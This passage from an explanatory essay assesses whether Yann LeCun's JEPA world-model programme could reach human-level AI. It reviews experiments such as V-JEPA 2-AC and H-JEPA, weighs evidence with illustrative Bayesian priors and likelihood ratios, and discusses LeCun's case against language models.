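These steps alone have a useless solution. If the encoder gives every image the same list, the predictor is always right and has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. LeWorldModel prevents it with a penalty that grows when the lists for different images bunch together, so training minimises:

**‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + *λ* × penalty**

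The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual lists, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

To plan, the machine encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many action sequences, and selects those that end closest to the goal. Suppose the list held one number, a robot's position in a corridor, and the robot is at 0 with its goal at 3. "Right, right, right" ends at 3, a squared distance of 0, while "right, left, right" ends at 1, a squared distance of 4. The machine carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new observation, and replans.

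Small errors add up over a long plan, so LeWorldModel can plan only a short way ahead. To address this, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below, using a more abstract description. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first stage of that route becomes the goal for the level below.

### What the experiments have found

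The most practical result comes from controlling robot arms. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories where it had received no training. It completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

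Zhang and colleagues tested the hierarchy in simulation. In a task where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, a single-level model succeeded 18% of the time. A three-level model succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation to plan. The team also tested whether the hierarchy caused the improvement, which Sapient did not do in its original results for its Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They built a second hierarchy with the same data and settings, but made all its levels share one description of the world. The version with separate descriptions succeeded nearly twice as often in the maze, but the two hierarchies did about equally well in two of the other three simulated tasks.

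The same paper reports a serious failure when the team trained the system on DROID, a collection of videos in which people operate robot arms in many different places. The encoder learned to describe the background, which is easy to predict because it hardly changes within a video, and ignored the arm, so planning performance fell to zero. The team fixed this by also training the system to infer the action that came between two consecutive descriptions. With this change, the hierarchy again outperformed a single level, but the team has so far only compared its plans with recorded human movements, not tested them on a physical robot.

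LeCun left Meta to pursue the programme at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). It raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation before the investment, according to ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that AMI is still doing research and has no products or timetable to announce.

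### The case for and against

The best argument for LeCun's programme is that it gives a specific reason for machines to ignore much of what they see, and the experiments partly support it. In the maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost the details of its legs, as the theory implies. Learning mostly from video also avoids the weakness that the General Problem Solver and Cyc shared, since nobody has to write down how objects behave.

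The best argument against this approach is that nobody has shown it produces the breadth of human intelligence. The systems move simulated robots and real arms, mostly on tasks that their developers chose. People also supply a picture of each goal, and V-JEPA 2-AC relied on them for intermediate goals too, much as the General Problem Solver relied on programmers to formulate every problem. H-JEPA removes part of this dependence by finding its own intermediate goals.

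The failure on varied scenes is more worrying than a low score because it bears on the theory's central assumption that unpredictable details are usually unimportant. Here the background was the easiest thing to predict, even though the arm was what mattered. One extra training signal solved the problem. If each new kind of data needs another such fix, the theory will depend heavily on its designers' judgement of what matters.

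World models could also succeed without JEPA. In November 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an abstract description of a scene but then reconstructs the scene as video. People can then compare the prediction with what happens. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports good benchmark results, though it relies on the developers' announcement.

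### Which claim is at issue?

LeCun's programme could be right about how animals learn, lead to human-level AI, or do so by a certain date. AMI has announced no date, and LeCun doesn't doubt that machines can match people, so the claim to assess is that **a machine built mainly on JEPA world models will reach human level**.

LeCun's own position is more cautious. In February 2026 he published *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The paper rejects both the goal of general intelligence and the idea of "one paradigm to rule them all". They argue that people are specialists who don't notice what they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with a computer.

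Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true but doesn't settle much, because most people who want general intelligence mean the ability to learn the range of tasks people can, not every possible task.

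The paper proposes a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is the ability to learn to outdo people at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they can't. It would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. That is a more useful standard than a list of skills, though the paper doesn't specify which tasks count as useful. It recommends world models and endorses the case for architectures such as JEPA, but requires neither. The paper's main argument would survive if JEPA failed, so a reader who wants to test the programme has to use the stronger claim about architectures.

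### Setting a prior

All the numbers in the steps below are illustrations, not measurements.

Grand theories of intelligence are one defensible reference class. The earlier count of 20 theories gave a base rate of 2.5%, with the scaling hypothesis counted as half a success.

Another reference class is general-purpose ideas for neural networks. Backpropagation, convolutional networks and the transformer became standard parts of leading systems, but Boltzmann machines and capsule networks, both championed by Geoffrey Hinton, did not. If 3 in 10 such ideas become standard, and 1 in 3 of those would be enough to build human-level AI on, the prior is 10%. This is probably too high, because people remember successful ideas better than failed ones.

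Neither reference class is clearly right. The programme is as ambitious as the grand theories, but unlike many of them, it already has working systems. A reader can do the calculation with each prior and see how much the answer changes.

### Weighing the evidence

Each likelihood ratio below takes the evidence above it as given, so they can be multiplied.

| Evidence | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
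|---|---|
| A plausible reason to predict descriptions instead of pixels | 1 to 1.5 |
| Robot arms that handled unfamiliar objects | 1.2 to 2 |
| A hierarchy that helped in the maze, with a test of why | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Collapse on varied scenes without an extra training signal | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| No broad abilities four years after the position paper | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| **All of it together** | **0.65 to 3.6** |

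The ratios for the successes are small because a method can control robots very well and still not be enough for human-level AI. The last piece of evidence counts only slightly against the claim, since even a correct programme might need far more computing power and time.

A prior of 2.5% (odds of 1:39) becomes a probability between about 2% and 9%, and a prior of 10% (odds of 1:9) becomes one between about 7% and 29%. A reader could defend any figure in these ranges, but could not use this evidence to defend 90%.

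The next table shows what stronger evidence would do, with illustrative figures throughout.

| Prior | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |

Moving from the lowest prior to the highest multiplies the odds by about 25, and moving from the lowest ratio to the highest multiplies them by 20, so the two inputs matter about equally across the table. But for LeCun's programme today, the prior matters more. The evidence for it is weaker than even the smallest ratio in the table, and the odds change less than sixfold between the least and most favourable readings of that evidence. Further research can change the ratio more than the prior.

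### What should change people's minds?

A sceptic should look for success across a broad range of tasks chosen by people outside the programme. Suppose independent researchers gave one JEPA system dozens of unrelated tasks, including some that involve language or mathematics, and it learned them from fewer examples than well-tuned rivals. If 60% of programmes that can reach human level would pass this test and 3% of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 20. A sceptic who had given JEPA a 4% chance of reaching human level should then raise that to about 45%.

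Smaller results would help too:

- **Physical robots.** H-JEPA succeeds in unfamiliar homes or workshops, where mistakes change what the robot sees next.
- **Scale.** The advantage over pixel prediction persists in models a thousand times larger.
- **A fair comparison.** Replacing JEPA with an equally well-tuned generative model of the same size removes most of the benefit.

A supporter should lose confidence if JEPA systems fail the broad test despite plenty of data and computing power. With the same percentages, failure has a likelihood ratio of 40/97, or about 0.41, which would lower a credence of 29% to about 14%. The drop is limited because many correct programmes would fail such a hard test at first. Supporters should also lose confidence if each new type of data causes another collapse, or if systems such as PAN 2 consistently plan better with the same resources.

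Agreeing on such results in advance is useful because otherwise a supporter can blame any failure on a shortage of computing power, and a sceptic can dismiss any success as narrow.

### The claim that language models will fail

LeCun's negative claim, that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, is also sweeping and should go through the same steps. It too belongs to more than one reference class. Claims that a particular method would not be enough for general intelligence have an excellent record, since means-ends analysis, the single-layer perceptron and Cyc all fell short. Claims that machines would never do certain things have a poor record where they could be tested. Suppose the first class gives a prior of 90% and the second gives 30%.

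One argument for the negative claim is about errors. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and Goldfeder and colleagues say their errors "diverge exponentially" as the text gets longer. A slide they cite from a lecture by LeCun gives the reasoning. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* steps are right is:

**(1 − *e*)ⁿ**

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct. Models can correct some mistakes, for example by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the code. The software tasks that the best systems can complete have also kept getting longer.

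Another flaw in the argument is that it also counts against JEPA, whose prediction errors accumulate over long plans, as Maes and colleagues acknowledge. They reduce the damage by having the machine look again and make a new plan. If checking against the world answers the objection for JEPA, it can help a language model as well.

LeCun also argues that a four-year-old learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. This is good evidence that text leaves things out. But comparing raw amounts of data would exaggerate the gap, since JEPA is based on the idea that much of what a camera records is not worth predicting.

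A third argument is about whether models can keep learning after release. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader cited AI researcher Steven Byrnes's view that training a system to imitate people cannot turn it into one that keeps learning. Another replied that current models do learn from trial and error during training, and that companies choose to stop the learning before release. The limitation may therefore be partly a commercial choice, but the reply doesn't show that a model could keep learning for years without losing old skills.

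Suppose the progress of systems built on language models since 2022 was 30% as likely if the negative claim is true as if it is false, and the other arguments roughly cancel out. The 90% prior then falls to about 73%, and the 30% prior to about 11%. Someone who starts between those two priors may well end up undecided.

The result also depends on what counts as a language model. Today's systems learn from text, images, trial and error, and the use of software. LeCun's claim is much more plausible if he means a system trained only to continue text, but few companies now build such systems. If he means any system with a language model at its centre, the claim is interesting but needs stronger evidence.

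Even if language models don't reach human level, JEPA may not either. Some other world model, or an approach nobody has proposed, could succeed instead. And if language models do reach human level, JEPA could still be a second route.

### Believing a theory and testing it

It can be reasonable to work on JEPA even with a low credence in it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see what it can do. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably pursue a less successful one that was making faster progress. Otherwise scientists would rarely work on new theories, because an established rival has usually already solved more problems.

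Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* shows what can go wrong when people confuse deciding what to believe with deciding what to test. In it, a security guard hears a noise each night and assumes it is the wind. He is nearly always right, but a rock with "it's the wind" written on it would be right just as often, and the shop hired him for the rare night when there is a robber. Someone who dismisses every grand theory of intelligence will also nearly always be right, but if they use the same rule to decide which theories to test, they will miss any that is correct.

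Alexander also warns that people may mistake several such guards for independent experts. If ten reviewers reject JEPA only because earlier theories failed, their agreement adds no evidence beyond those failures.

Suppose a funder gives a theory a 2% chance of being right. Developing it fully would cost $10 million, and the result would be worth $100 million if the theory is right and nothing if it is wrong. The expected return is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million, so developing it now has an expected loss of $8 million.

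Now suppose a $50,000 test exists that 80% of right theories and 5% of wrong ones would pass. The funder can run the test and develop the theory only if it passes:

1. The theory is right and passes with a probability of 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%.
2. It is wrong and passes with a probability of 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%.
3. The total probability of passing is 6.5%, so a theory that passes has a 1.6/6.5, or about 25%, chance of being right.
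4. The expected value is 1.6% of $100 million, minus 6.5% of $10 million, minus the $50,000 test. This is a gain of $900,000.

The funder should pay for the test even though the theory is almost certainly wrong. The test would be worth running at any cost below $950,000. If the theory fails the test, its chance of being right drops to about 0.4%, and the funder should stop funding it.

Researchers can already test parts of LeCun's programme cheaply. LeWorldModel has only 15 million adjustable weights and can be trained in a few hours on a single graphics processor. A university group could check whether it still avoids collapse on a new kind of video without believing that JEPA will ever lead to human-level AI. AMI's investors have committed much more, but they don't need to believe it either, since a world model that only made robots more useful could still repay them.
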